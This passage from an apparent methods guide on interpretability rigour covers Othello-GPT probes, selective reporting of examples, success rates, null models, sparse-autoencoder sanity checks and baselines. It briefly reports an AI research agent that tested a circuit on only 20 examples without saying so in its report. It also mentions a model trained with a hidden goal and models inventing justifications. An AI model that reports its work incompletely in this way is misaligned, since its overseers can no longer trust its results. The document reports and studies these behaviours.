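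All of this was exploration. Nanda looked at many neurons and followed the ones that stood out, so he couldn't use the neuron that gave him the idea to confirm it. But the guess explained why the earlier linear probes had failed. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so the direction that represents it reverses with every move. The two signals cancel out when a linear probe for "black" is trained on all the moves together.

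If the guess was right, a linear probe trained only on Black's turns should also work on White's turns once its "black" and "white" labels were swapped. Nanda trained such a probe and it did, though less accurately in the corners. This confirmatory test was small, covering 100 games and leaving out the opening and closing moves, where the model behaves differently.

His first interventions were still exploratory. He flipped discs by reversing the model's activations along the probe's direction, and the legal moves changed roughly as expected. But he tried only a handful of cases, and he adjusted the layer and strength of the intervention when the first settings didn't work well. He called this the weakest part of the investigation.

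Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) ran the larger test that September in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, evaluating new probes on 1,000 held-out games. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with 75% for linear probes with the old labels and 98.7% for nonlinear ones. The baseline of about 35% for linear probes on a randomly initialised network looks wrong, because always guessing "empty" would be right about half the time. The comparison with the old labels is more informative, because it uses the same trained model and the same type of probe.

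To test their interventions, Nanda and colleagues used the error measure and 1,000-case design of Li and colleagues, so they couldn't choose a metric that suited their own method. Adding a direction to the activations gave 0.10 errors per case, compared with 0.12 for the more complicated nonlinear method and 2.72 for no intervention. The results depended on how many layers they changed. The test would have been stricter if they had chosen that number on separate games first.

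The same paper reports a new exploratory finding that, late in the game, the legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. If the model always worked out the board before choosing a move, the board should appear first. Nanda and colleagues take the finding as a hint that the model may also have a simpler method for nearly full boards.

These tests used fresh games but the same model that Li and colleagues had trained. Another team trained its own Othello models for *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) and again found a linear representation that influenced the next move at certain layers. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) used a different method on several language models, and its results support the broader claim that such models learn the board. The linear account now has much better support than it did after Nanda's 20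 hours of work.

### When readers take exploration for confirmation

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes strict statistical standards but exempts exploratory work, because the purpose of such work is to generate hypotheses. For other work, it argues that researchers should treat explanations as statistical estimates, report their uncertainty and compare them with results from networks that lack the claimed mechanism. It also calls for preregistered analyses.

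The exemption no longer makes sense once someone relies on the hypothesis as a finding. A team that builds on the best of 144 heads will plan around an 80% effect that may not exist. Others may abandon a good approach. Nanda wrote that a truly nonlinear board would have made him notably more pessimistic about mechanistic interpretability. If researchers had treated the board's nonlinearity as settled, they would have had a reason to give up on simple probes. Overturning that conclusion took only a weekend, partly because Li and colleagues had released their model, data and code.

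Othello-GPT is also a risky example to cite in favour of speed, because people retell it for its success, just as a researcher picks the attention head with the best result. If 20 researchers each spend a weekend on a hunch and one gets a striking result, people will mostly read about that one. Nanda says that he was probably lucky and warns against generalising from one example. The case shows that fast exploration can find a correct hypothesis that a more careful paper missed, but not how often this happens.

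Until the paper appeared months later, readers of the original post had only a handful of interventions, some tuned by hand, and a probe tested on 100 games as evidence. Nanda had told them how long the work took and which part he trusted least, so they could decide whether to build on it or wait.

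## Choosing examples and reporting success rates

Most readers will remember the two or three prompts or neurons in a paper's main figures, which the researcher usually picked because they came out well. Picking them this way isn't dishonest, since readers learn more from a clear case than from a cluttered one. But a hand-picked example shows only that something happened at least once. To judge how often it happens, readers need to know what else the researcher looked at.

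### What a single example can prove

A single example can sometimes be enough evidence. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn argue that some patterns are too complex to be noise or a measurement artefact, and so must reflect something real in the object under study. They call this the signal of structure. Their main example, as in *Zoom In*, is the discovery of cells. Robert Hooke's drawing of what he saw through an early microscope would be good evidence even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens and left them out. Olah and Jermyn make the same argument about the weights between curve-detecting neurons in an image classifier, as part of a wider case for qualitative work in a young field.

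This kind of evidence shows that some structure exists, but not what it means or how common it is. Olah and Jermyn accept that the interpretation of the curve weights could still be disputed. They also say the evidence counts only if the structure does not come from another source. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered to an image classifier, can look impressively detailed, but some methods mostly reproduce the outlines of the original photograph. A researcher therefore has to rule out the input as the source of the structure before attributing it to the network.

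That is hard to do with language models because the sentences researchers read to label a neuron or an SAE feature have plenty of structure of their own.

### Patterns that depend on the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this problem in BERT, an older language model from Google. They looked up the sentences in several datasets that most activated neuron 221 in the model's final layer. The top questions from the website Quora asked about the meanings of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences described events and began with a date. The top sentences from novels had characters taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Someone who had used only one of these datasets would have formed a clear and consistent but wrong account of the neuron.

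To see how common this was, the team showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in the activations, or sentences drawn at random. The annotators didn't know which sets had been drawn at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and only 14% of the random sets, so they weren't just imagining patterns. But neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across four datasets, and random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82%).

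Bolukbasi and colleagues explain these patterns mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ones furthest out in any direction tend to resemble each other. It also places each dataset in its own region. The patterns were real, but most did not reveal a concept that a neuron detects in general.

The team also looked beyond the top ten by sorting each dataset by how strongly the sentences activated a neuron, splitting it into fifths, and counting how often common words appeared in each fifth. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall in the word's frequency. Only 1.9% showed a steady trend in all four datasets. Chance alone would produce a steady trend about 1.7% of the time in one dataset and far less often in all four, so some neurons do seem to track something general, though far fewer than the results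 from a single dataset suggest.

A quick partial check is to count how many datasets a neuron's top examples come from. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) reports this count for neurons that predict a particular next word, and each set of examples came from at least two datasets. The paper notes that the illusion could still occur for a neuron that activates strongly only in one kind of text.

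### Labels that fit only the strongest cases

Top examples also leave out the inputs that activate a neuron less strongly. OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to write and score explanations for 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 neurons drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations scored highest. On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the test phrases that fit its explanation (the precision), and only 50% of the phrases that activated it fit the explanation (the recall). For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

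These explanations had scored well because GPT-4's score used ten pieces of text, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron responds only to "2000". The error can lower the score only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in 1,000 does, the chance is about 0.5%, so an explanation that is half wrong will almost always get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues caught such errors by writing sentences containing the words that each explanation covers.

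They also tested whether the neurons had the effects that their labels imply, by taking neurons whose explanations mention a concept, such as locations, and patching in activations from another input. On most tasks, this changed the answer in the expected way about as often as patching randomly chosen neurons did. Neurons labelled as responding to numbers did better. Huang and colleagues still consider the explanations useful for generating hypotheses, which is fair given that each label is based on ten pieces of text.

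### Random samples can mislead too

Drawing examples at random prevents cherry-picking, but the resulting rate only applies to the kind of input the researcher sampled. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small models to close brackets in the right order. They simplified the vectors that determine where a model attends, as researchers often do to make a model easier to interpret. With as few as four dimensions left, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time on new strings with familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

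A researcher who trusted the simplified model would have underestimated the original. A different simplification, which made the model attend to a single position, instead did slightly better than the original on deeply nested brackets. Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in models trained on Java code. When they simplified one attention head that seems to copy repeated words, 75% of the predictions for such words stayed the same on Java, but as few as 61% did on other programming languages. More deeply nested Java code caused no noticeable drop, so not every change of input exposes a problem. All of these models were small.

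A random sample can also miss failures because they are rare. GPT-2 small picks the wrong name in fewer than 1% of Mary sentences, so a hundred random sentences will contain about one error. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, therefore scored the model's successes and errors separately. When they replaced everything outside the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues with averages, the circuit chose the same name as the full model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. A single score for all sentences would have been about 99%, which would have hidden the low agreement on errors.

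Three circuits found by automated methods did little better, reproducing between 11% and 42% of the errors. Errors tend to be close calls that a small disturbance can flip, which explains part of the gap on some other tasks. But on the Mary task, a gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close. A circuit that gives the right answer where the model gave a wrong one does little to explain why the model failed.

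### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a method gives a clear explanation for 25% of prompts. A researcher who tries ten prompts will get at least one clear explanation 94% of the time (1 − 0.75^10). Finding three for a paper takes 12 tries on average. A reader who sees only those three can't distinguish this method from one that always works.

Even when prompts are chosen at random, a perfect record on a small sample doesn't rule out frequent failures. Ten successes in ten tries are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 26%, because a method that fails that often still has about a 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row (0.74^10). A hundred successes in a hundred tries would lower that limit to 3%.

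### Anthropic's "about a quarter"

The 25% in this example is close to a real figure. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which found the "Texas" step in the question about Dallas, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs. These diagrams show which features are active on one prompt and how they influence each other and the output. The paper reports that the graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. It presents its published examples as existence proofs, and notes that they are successes and a biased sample, and that even a successful graph captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

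This disclosure is unusually frank, and without it a long series of successful case studies would suggest that the method usually works. But the team doesn't say how many prompts it tried, how it chose them or what counted as satisfying, and it concedes that the rate is hard to quantify precisely. The 95% interval around a quarter would run from about 9% to 49% if the team succeeded on 5 of 20 prompts, and from about 21% to 29% if it succeeded on 100 of 400.

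Neither interval would be a good guide to other prompts unless the team had chosen its prompts at random from a defined set. People tend to try prompts they expect to be interesting. The rate on ordinary requests could be much lower than a quarter if the team favoured prompts that suited the method, or higher if it favoured difficult ones.

Lindsey and colleagues give better rates for narrower questions. In a model trained to have a hidden goal, they found a feature related to that goal and tested it on 100 short messages. It was active on all 100 when they formatted the messages as a conversation with an AI assistant, and on only one without that formatting. They also report finding features for a planned rhyme in about half of the poems they investigated. They note that the model may not always plan or their tool may have missed some plans, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model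 plans.

Attribution graphs rely on a more interpretable stand-in for the original model. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), reports how often the two agree on the most likely next word. For a small 18-layer model, the best stand-in agreed on 50% of randomly sampled prompts, which were limited to those the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Because the paper states this sampling rule, readers can tell that the 50% leaves out easy predictions and all of the model's errors.

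### Success rates reported in 2026

Such rates are scarce partly because measuring them by hand takes so long. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) note that annotating a single graph can take a researcher one to two hours, so grading a random sample of 100 could take a month of full-time work. They had a language model do the annotation instead, for about five cents per small graph. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, it found the intermediate step in 97, which gives a 95% interval of about 91% to 99%. They found that in two of the three misses, the graph contained the relevant features but the language model had failed to group them, and in the third, the graph contained no such features.

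Patel and colleagues then tried an open-ended search. They annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had a language model pick the ten most promising, and judged two of those interesting. Neither 2 out of 10 nor 2 out of 1,000 is a success rate for the method, because nobody reviewed the other 990. The 97% is a proper success rate, but only for questions designed to need an intermediate step.

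Filtering can exclude most cases even when researchers start from real failures. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why models fail on standard benchmarks by tracing a wrong word back to the input and the model's internal states. They kept only clean cases, in which replacing one wrong word was enough to fix the failure and the model had clearly preferred the wrong word. That left 17% of the failures on a benchmark for AI agents and 41% of those on maths problems. The method explained most of the clean cases on three of the four benchmarks, but left many of the maths failures unexplained. Because Tan and colleagues report how much they filtered out, readers can tell that explaining every clean case on the agent benchmark would still cover only 17% of the failures there.

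Researchers select tasks as well as prompts, as Casper complained. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) points out that most of the field's successful explanations still come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, whereas an agent's mistakes build up over many steps.

*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) reports that three language models, asked to explain another system's wrong actions, each made up justifications in at least 16 of 20 cases. The paper acknowledges that its logs contain too little detail about how the 20 cases were chosen to rule out cherry-picking. Even if the cases had been chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 20 would be about 56% to 94%. The paper recommends using at least 100 cases and preregistering the selection rule.

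Automated research has the same problem. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), an AI research agent evaluated a circuit on only the first 20 examples and didn't mention this in its report. An automated checker found the discrepancy by running the full dataset.

### A reporting procedure

As in any confirmatory test, a researcher who wants to report a success rate should decide in advance which inputs the claim covers and what counts as a success, then draw a random sample of those inputs. If the claim is about how a model produces a behaviour, the sample should include enough of the model's errors to report them separately.

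The examples used to study a neuron or feature should come from more than one dataset and include inputs that activate it strongly, moderately, weakly and not at all. They should also include inputs chosen because they fit the proposed label, since random text rarely contains them.

If success is a matter of judgement, two people should grade the sample without knowing which items are controls, and report how often they disagreed. People differ a lot in these judgements. In the BERT study, one annotator found a pattern in 56% of the sets and another in 92%.

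The paper can still open with its best example, as long as it labels the example as such and shows a few random cases and some failures alongside it. Lan and colleagues also want researchers to use random or complete slices of the data and to report negative cases. One sentence is enough to report the success rate: "We drew 100 prompts at random from this dataset, excluded none, and found a clear explanation for 31 (95% interval: 22% to 41%)." If the examples are not a random sample, the researcher can say which part of the evidence is free of selection. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, does this well. It states that the 86 targets of one test came from its case studies and are not an independent sample, but that nobody hand-picked the pairs of features tested within each graph.

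Estimating a success rate doesn't require a huge sample. Grading 20 random graphs by hand takes about a week at most. The confidence interval will be wide, but 20 graphs are enough to distinguish a method that works a quarter of the time from one that nearly always works. A researcher who can't spare a week can at least say that the examples are hand-picked and roughly how many others they tried.

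## Running null models and simple baselines

A success rate is hard to interpret without a comparison. A method that gives a clear explanation for 31 of 100 random prompts might do almost as well on a network that has learned nothing, or a much simpler method might do better. Researchers check for false findings by running exactly the same analysis on a null model, which is a system known to lack the claimed mechanism, such as a network with random weights. They also compare their method with a baseline, a simpler method applied to the same task, to find out whether their own adds anything.

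A method can beat a null model but not a simple baseline. Suppose a probe predicts whether a film review is positive with 85% accuracy from a trained model's activations, and with 70% accuracy from a random network's. The probe has found something that the model learned in training. But if a program that counts words such as "awful" and "superb" also reaches 85%, the model's activations aren't needed to classify reviews this accurately.

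### Early sanity checks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from that study and lists similar results for most kinds of interpretability method. In one of the earliest, from 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers and recomputed their saliency maps. A map that shows what a classifier has learned should then change beyond recognition, but some methods still produced plausible maps.

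In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang designed a check for probes that keeps the trained model but replaces the real task with a control task. In a control task, each word gets a random label, so "store" might always be a 7 and "drink" always a 3. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can only get them right by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scored 97% at telling nouns from verbs and 93% on random labels, the 97% would mostly reflect how much the probe can memorise.

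### Testing against random networks

The *Dead Salmons* paper tests BERT with all its weights randomised, comparing the network's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews with whether each sentence is positive or negative. Without a correction for the number of tests, many of the correlations are statistically significant. A correction would remove them, but a simple probe on the same random network also predicts sentiment better than chance, and that effect is real. Random layers transform information about the words without erasing it, so "awful" and "superb" still produce different activations, which a probe can learn to tell apart.

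Guessing is therefore the wrong comparison for a probe. The paper proposes analysing a number of null networks, B, in the same way as the trained one, and calculating

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1),

where k is the number of null networks that score at least as high as the trained one. The extra 1 on each line counts the trained network itself. If it were no different from the null networks, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 scores, so it would come top by luck once in every B + 1 experiments.

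With 20 null networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If one null network matches the trained one, the p-value rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. With 100 null networks, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.0099. The test is valid for any number of null networks, so the main reason to run more is to be able to report a smaller p-value.

The paper applies the test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks as the null each time. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because the gap between it and the random networks grew in the later layers, and an experiment with 1,000 sentences may be too small to confirm it.

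The next set of probes read parts of speech, such as noun or verb. Only the probes on BERT's middle layers did better than those on random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they did better than a simple guess. The other layers also contain the information, but much of it comes from the words themselves, since "store" is usually a noun, whatever the sentence. The comparison with random networks separates what the layers compute from what the input provides.

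The last experiment uses a probe on a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Its null networks keep the trained word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words at the model's input) and randomise the layers above them. The score is R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average location. The embeddings alone scored about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38. The trained layers preserved slightly more geographic information than the random ones, and the difference was clearly significant by the end of the model. So the trained layers build on the geographic information in the embeddings, but the probe gets most of its accuracy from the embeddings.

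### Choosing a null model

The geography experiment would have given a different result with fully random networks, because those would have lost the embeddings too. Researchers therefore need to decide which explanation they want to rule out, and to report which null model they used.

| Null model | What it removes | What researchers can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Everything learned in training | Whether the method reports a finding in an untrained network |
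| Random layers, trained embeddings | What the layers learned | Whether the result was already present in the embeddings |
| One block of layers reinitialised | What that block learned | Whether the result depends on that block |
| Shuffled labels | The link between inputs and labels | Whether the method can fit labels that mean nothing |
| Rotated activations | The role of individual neurons | Whether the result is specific to the model's neurons |

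Rotating all the activations together mixes the neurons but preserves every distance and angle between the activations. Comparing results before and after the rotation is useful for testing claims about single neurons, but not for testing an ordinary linear probe, which does equally well on both. Bolukbasi and colleagues made much the same comparison when they found that random directions in BERT produced recognisable patterns about as often as neurons did.

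Random networks are a poor null model for circuits. GPT-2 small with random weights doesn't systematically assign a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John", so it has no behaviour for a circuit to explain. A better baseline is randomly chosen sets of 26 heads in the trained model, which show whether the proposed circuit does better than an arbitrary one of the same size.

Beating a random network is an easy test to pass, as *Dead Salmons* concedes. A trained network differs from a random one in many ways, so a significant result shows that training matters but not that the proposed mechanism is correct. The problem is worse for methods that search for a direction and then intervene on it. In *Methodological disaster zone*, Potts notes that a large enough network, even a random one, will almost certainly contain some direction that matches almost any target. Potts and colleagues have long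 compared their method with random baselines. Potts also recommends testing whether a direction works on new kinds of input, because the structure they found in random networks failed that test.

Failing to beat the null model can also mislead. The first linear probes on Othello-GPT did only slightly better than probes on a random network, although the model had a clear linear representation of the board. The comparison correctly showed that those probes found little, but this was because they used "black" and "white" as labels.

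### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The most widely discussed null result concerns SAEs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of these versions kept the trained embeddings, while others randomised those too. They also trained SAEs on the models as they were before training. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that even repeated words had different inputs.

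The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE and scored them automatically. A large language model read text that activated a feature and wrote an explanation of the feature. It then read passages with certain words marked and used the explanation to judge whether those words activated the feature. The researchers expected the noise control to score at chance.

The scores for random and trained models were far closer to each other than to those for the noise control. Other standard measures, such as how accurately the SAE reproduced the activations, were also broadly similar. A researcher could not have told from these numbers alone which SAEs came from a trained model.

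Heap and colleagues first posted the paper in 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and wrote that SAEs might provide only limited insight into what a model has learned. It appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In this version, they attribute the result to the automated interpretability scores and state that it does not mean SAEs fail to learn meaningful features from trained models. This claim is much narrower, and the experiment supports it better.

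An objection to the original version helps explain the change. A participant in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* argued that SAEs trained on random models mostly learn features that respond to a single token (a word or piece of a word). Even a random model gives each token its own pattern of activations. Single-token features, such as one that responds only to "file", are the easiest to explain, so they get high scores. The participant noted that all the random-model examples in the paper's appendix were of this kind.

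A handful of examples is weak evidence, but Heap and colleagues had measured something similar by calculating how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it stayed lower and did not grow. So SAEs for trained models differ from SAEs for random models in a way the usual scores don't show.

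Anthropic researchers had already run a random-weight control in 2023, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, one of the papers that made SAEs popular. They trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights and read through the features. Many responded to single tokens, and others responded to seemingly arbitrary mixtures of contexts, such as bits of computer code, that the team couldn't make sense of. They concluded that training had given the trained model a richer structure than the text alone would.

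The studies from 2023 and 2025 agree more than their titles suggest. People who read the features could tell a trained model from a random one, but an automatic score could not. Researchers came to rely on automatic scores as SAEs grew to tens of thousands of features, because nobody could read them all. Heap and colleagues showed, across many layers and much larger models, that these scores do not capture the difference human readers had found. The forum participant who objected to the interpretation still called the paper a valid contribution.

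### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder determines which dictionary items are active and how strongly. Its decoder stores a direction for each item and adds up the active ones to rebuild the activations. An SAE that has learned the model's real features should do much better than one that was prevented from learning them.

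The team built three such baselines. The first freezes the decoder, so its directions stay random and only the encoder learns. The second freezes the encoder, so each item switches on according to a random rule and only the decoder learns. The third has a soft-frozen decoder, in which each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so it can turn by at most about 37 degrees.

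They compared these with fully trained SAEs on three tests:

- **Interpretability.** A language model describes a feature and then uses the description to predict which passages activate it. The baselines reached 0.87 and the trained SAEs 0.90, where guessing would score 0.5.
- **Sparse probing.** The researchers pick the single dictionary item that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, and measure how well it classifies new ones. The baselines reached 0.69 and the trained SAEs 0.72.
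- **Causal editing.** The researchers swap some of the SAE's values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should now place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The baselines reached 0.73 and the trained SAEs 0.72.

The scores are for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. The close results for probing and editing come from different baselines.

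| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder came close on probing but fell well behind on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Across all models and settings, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so the non-significant results don't show that the methods are equally good. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines match trained SAEs, but the gaps are small for features that are supposed to be the model's own.

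The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because its directions can partly match real features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a real feature has practically no chance of lying within 37 degrees of any of the SAE's 73,728 random directions, so the dictionary can't contain a close match for it. But a direction that starts at right angles to a feature and turns 37 degrees towards it reaches a cosine similarity of 0.6, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The team also tried a stricter limit, which would allow a similarity of only about 0.31 in the same case, and the editing score fell just slightly, to 0.68. A weak match with the real features may therefore be enough for most of the score, which would still be a flaw in the test.

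The editing test's score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, or about 0.5 overall. The trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on a later layer of Gemma and on a Llama model, so a baseline that nearly matches them there is matching a method that barely works.

The team gives a simpler explanation for high scores on sparse probing. With tens of thousands of items to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, just as the best of 144 useless attention heads can look important.

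These comparisons are better evidence about the metrics than about SAEs. If a dictionary of nearly random directions scores 0.87 for interpretability, an SAE's score of 0.90 is not good evidence that it has found real features, though it may have found them. In its preprint abstract, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. Its ICML abstract concludes only that current metrics cannot certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. As with Heap and colleagues, the more cautious version fits the evidence better.

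The team's evidence against SAEs themselves comes from a separate experiment on artificial data, where they knew the true features. Three of the four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth did better. The artificial features switched on independently of each other, unlike those in real models, but the team found a similar pattern on a benchmark with correlated features.

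Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, and recommended dropping two of its metrics. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* compares every SAE stability score with the score random dictionaries would get, so readers can see how much of it is due to chance.

### Comparing a method with something simpler

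A method that passes every null test may still be a poor choice for a particular job. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs improve probing over methods that don't use them. SAEs first looked promising for spotting misleading correlations in a dataset, finding poor-quality data, and building probes that read several tokens at once, but simple methods without SAEs gave similar results. The team does not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

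A baseline should have access to the same information as the method it is compared with. If an SAE-based probe uses every token of a sentence and an ordinary probe uses only the last, comparing them provides little evidence about SAEs, because the extra tokens might explain the whole advantage.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a similar comparison in March 2025. The team reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and made SAE research a lower priority.

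Steering had looked like the best case for SAEs since Anthropic's Golden Gate demonstration. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) added the missing comparison with prompting. According to Potts, one of the co-authors, SAEs were not competitive for this kind of steering, and no method that works on a model's internals did better than prompting at the basic version of the task.

How much a comparison with prompting matters depends on the original claim. If the Golden Gate demonstration was meant to show that a feature influences what the model writes, it succeeded, and the comparison is irrelevant, because a prompt can produce the same behaviour without showing which internal direction is involved. But if the claim is that SAEs are a good way to control models, they should be compared with prompting, the obvious alternative. Many people took the demonstration as evidence for both claims.

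*Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply to *AxBench*, argues that the SAEs did badly on the benchmark because of how their features were labelled. To steer towards a concept with an SAE, a researcher has to find the right feature, and *AxBench* relied on labels from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features. When the features were labelled differently, the SAEs did about as well as the benchmark's LoRA baseline, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of additional weights.

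This explanation is plausible. Huang and colleagues found that neurons labelled as responding to a concept often influenced it no more than random neurons did. Likewise, a feature that responds to text about bridges may not be the one that makes a model write about them. But the reply's full title, which continues *Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, makes a stronger claim than its conclusion, which is that SAEs match LoRA and are no panacea. LoRA is also not the simplest baseline, so matching it doesn't show whether SAEs can beat a well-written prompt.

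### Tuning both sides

In both of these disputes, the conclusion changed when someone put more effort into the losing side. Kantamneni and colleagues improved the baselines, and the SAEs' apparent advantages disappeared. The reply to *AxBench* improved the labels, and a large disadvantage for SAEs shrank. The result of comparing two methods therefore depends partly on how much effort the researchers put into each.

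If a researcher tunes a new method more than the baseline, the new method can score higher even when it is no better. Suppose both methods have a true accuracy of 80% at every setting, and the researcher tests them on 200 examples. Each measured accuracy will typically be off by about 3 percentage points. If the researcher reports the best of 20 settings for the new method but runs the baseline only once, the new method will score about 85% on average and the baseline 80%, assuming the errors are independent.

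Even a random baseline needs tuning. Korznikov and colleagues drew the random directions for their baselines either uniformly or to match the overall spread of the real activations. For the frozen decoder, they recommend matching the spread, which raised its explained variance on Gemma from 0.43 to 0.57. But for one type of SAE on the Llama model, the recommended version explained none of the variance and scored 0.50 on sparse probing, the same as guessing. The version with uniform directions scored 0.69, and the trained SAE scored 0.80. A team that followed the recommendation there would have reported that the trained SAE led by 30 points instead of 11.

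Researchers can also handicap the new method by accident. A concept might appear in a few SAE features at one layer and be spread over hundreds at another. If a study uses the same layer for every concept, this will hurt an SAE probe limited to a few features more than a baseline that can combine all the activations.

The remedy is to give each method a similar number of attempts, choose the settings on data kept separate from the final test, and report how many settings the researchers tried. It also helps to ask someone who believes in the losing method to tune it. *AxBench* and the reply to it have effectively served as this kind of check on each other, though it took more than a year.

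### What the checks cost

Many null models take little compute. The *Dead Salmons* paper points out that researchers can shuffle labels, rotate activations or reinitialise a block without retraining the model, and that several of these take at most one extra pass through the network. For a probe on a small model, 20 null runs take an afternoon at most.

Null runs take longer for SAEs because each one requires training another SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours per SAE on one high-end graphics processor, so adding their three baselines takes about 36 hours, and twenty null runs would take ten days. Researchers will usually have to use only a few runs and report the size of the gap between the real and null results instead of a p-value.

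Simple alternatives often cost far less than the method under test. Potts estimates that training Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, would cost between $210,000 and $350,000 in computing power, and argues that training thousands of small supervised probes is often cheaper than training one large SAE. The training cost matters less to someone who downloads the finished SAEs for free. Potts also says the team built the *AxBench* benchmark in a few months on a very small budget.

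During exploration, tuning a baseline for every idea would waste effort on ideas that are about to fail anyway, but a quick null run can save time. Someone who finds sentiment in a randomly initialised BERT on the first afternoon won't spend a month on a theory of how the trained model represents it.

A null model also adds less when researchers predict a result too specific to happen by accident. Replacing Texas with California made Claude answer "Sacramento", and few readers would have expected a random change to do that. A probe's 85% accuracy or an SAE's interpretability score of 0.90 doesn't confirm such a specific prediction, and readers can't judge either number without knowing what a random network or a simpler method would have scored.

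## Testing a claim by intervening on the model

Most interventions give a number, such as the share of the model's performance that one attention head restores, rather than a result as clear-cut as the swap of Texas for California. That share depends on how the researcher disrupted the model, what they replaced the original activation with and how they scored the outcome.

### Computing a patching score

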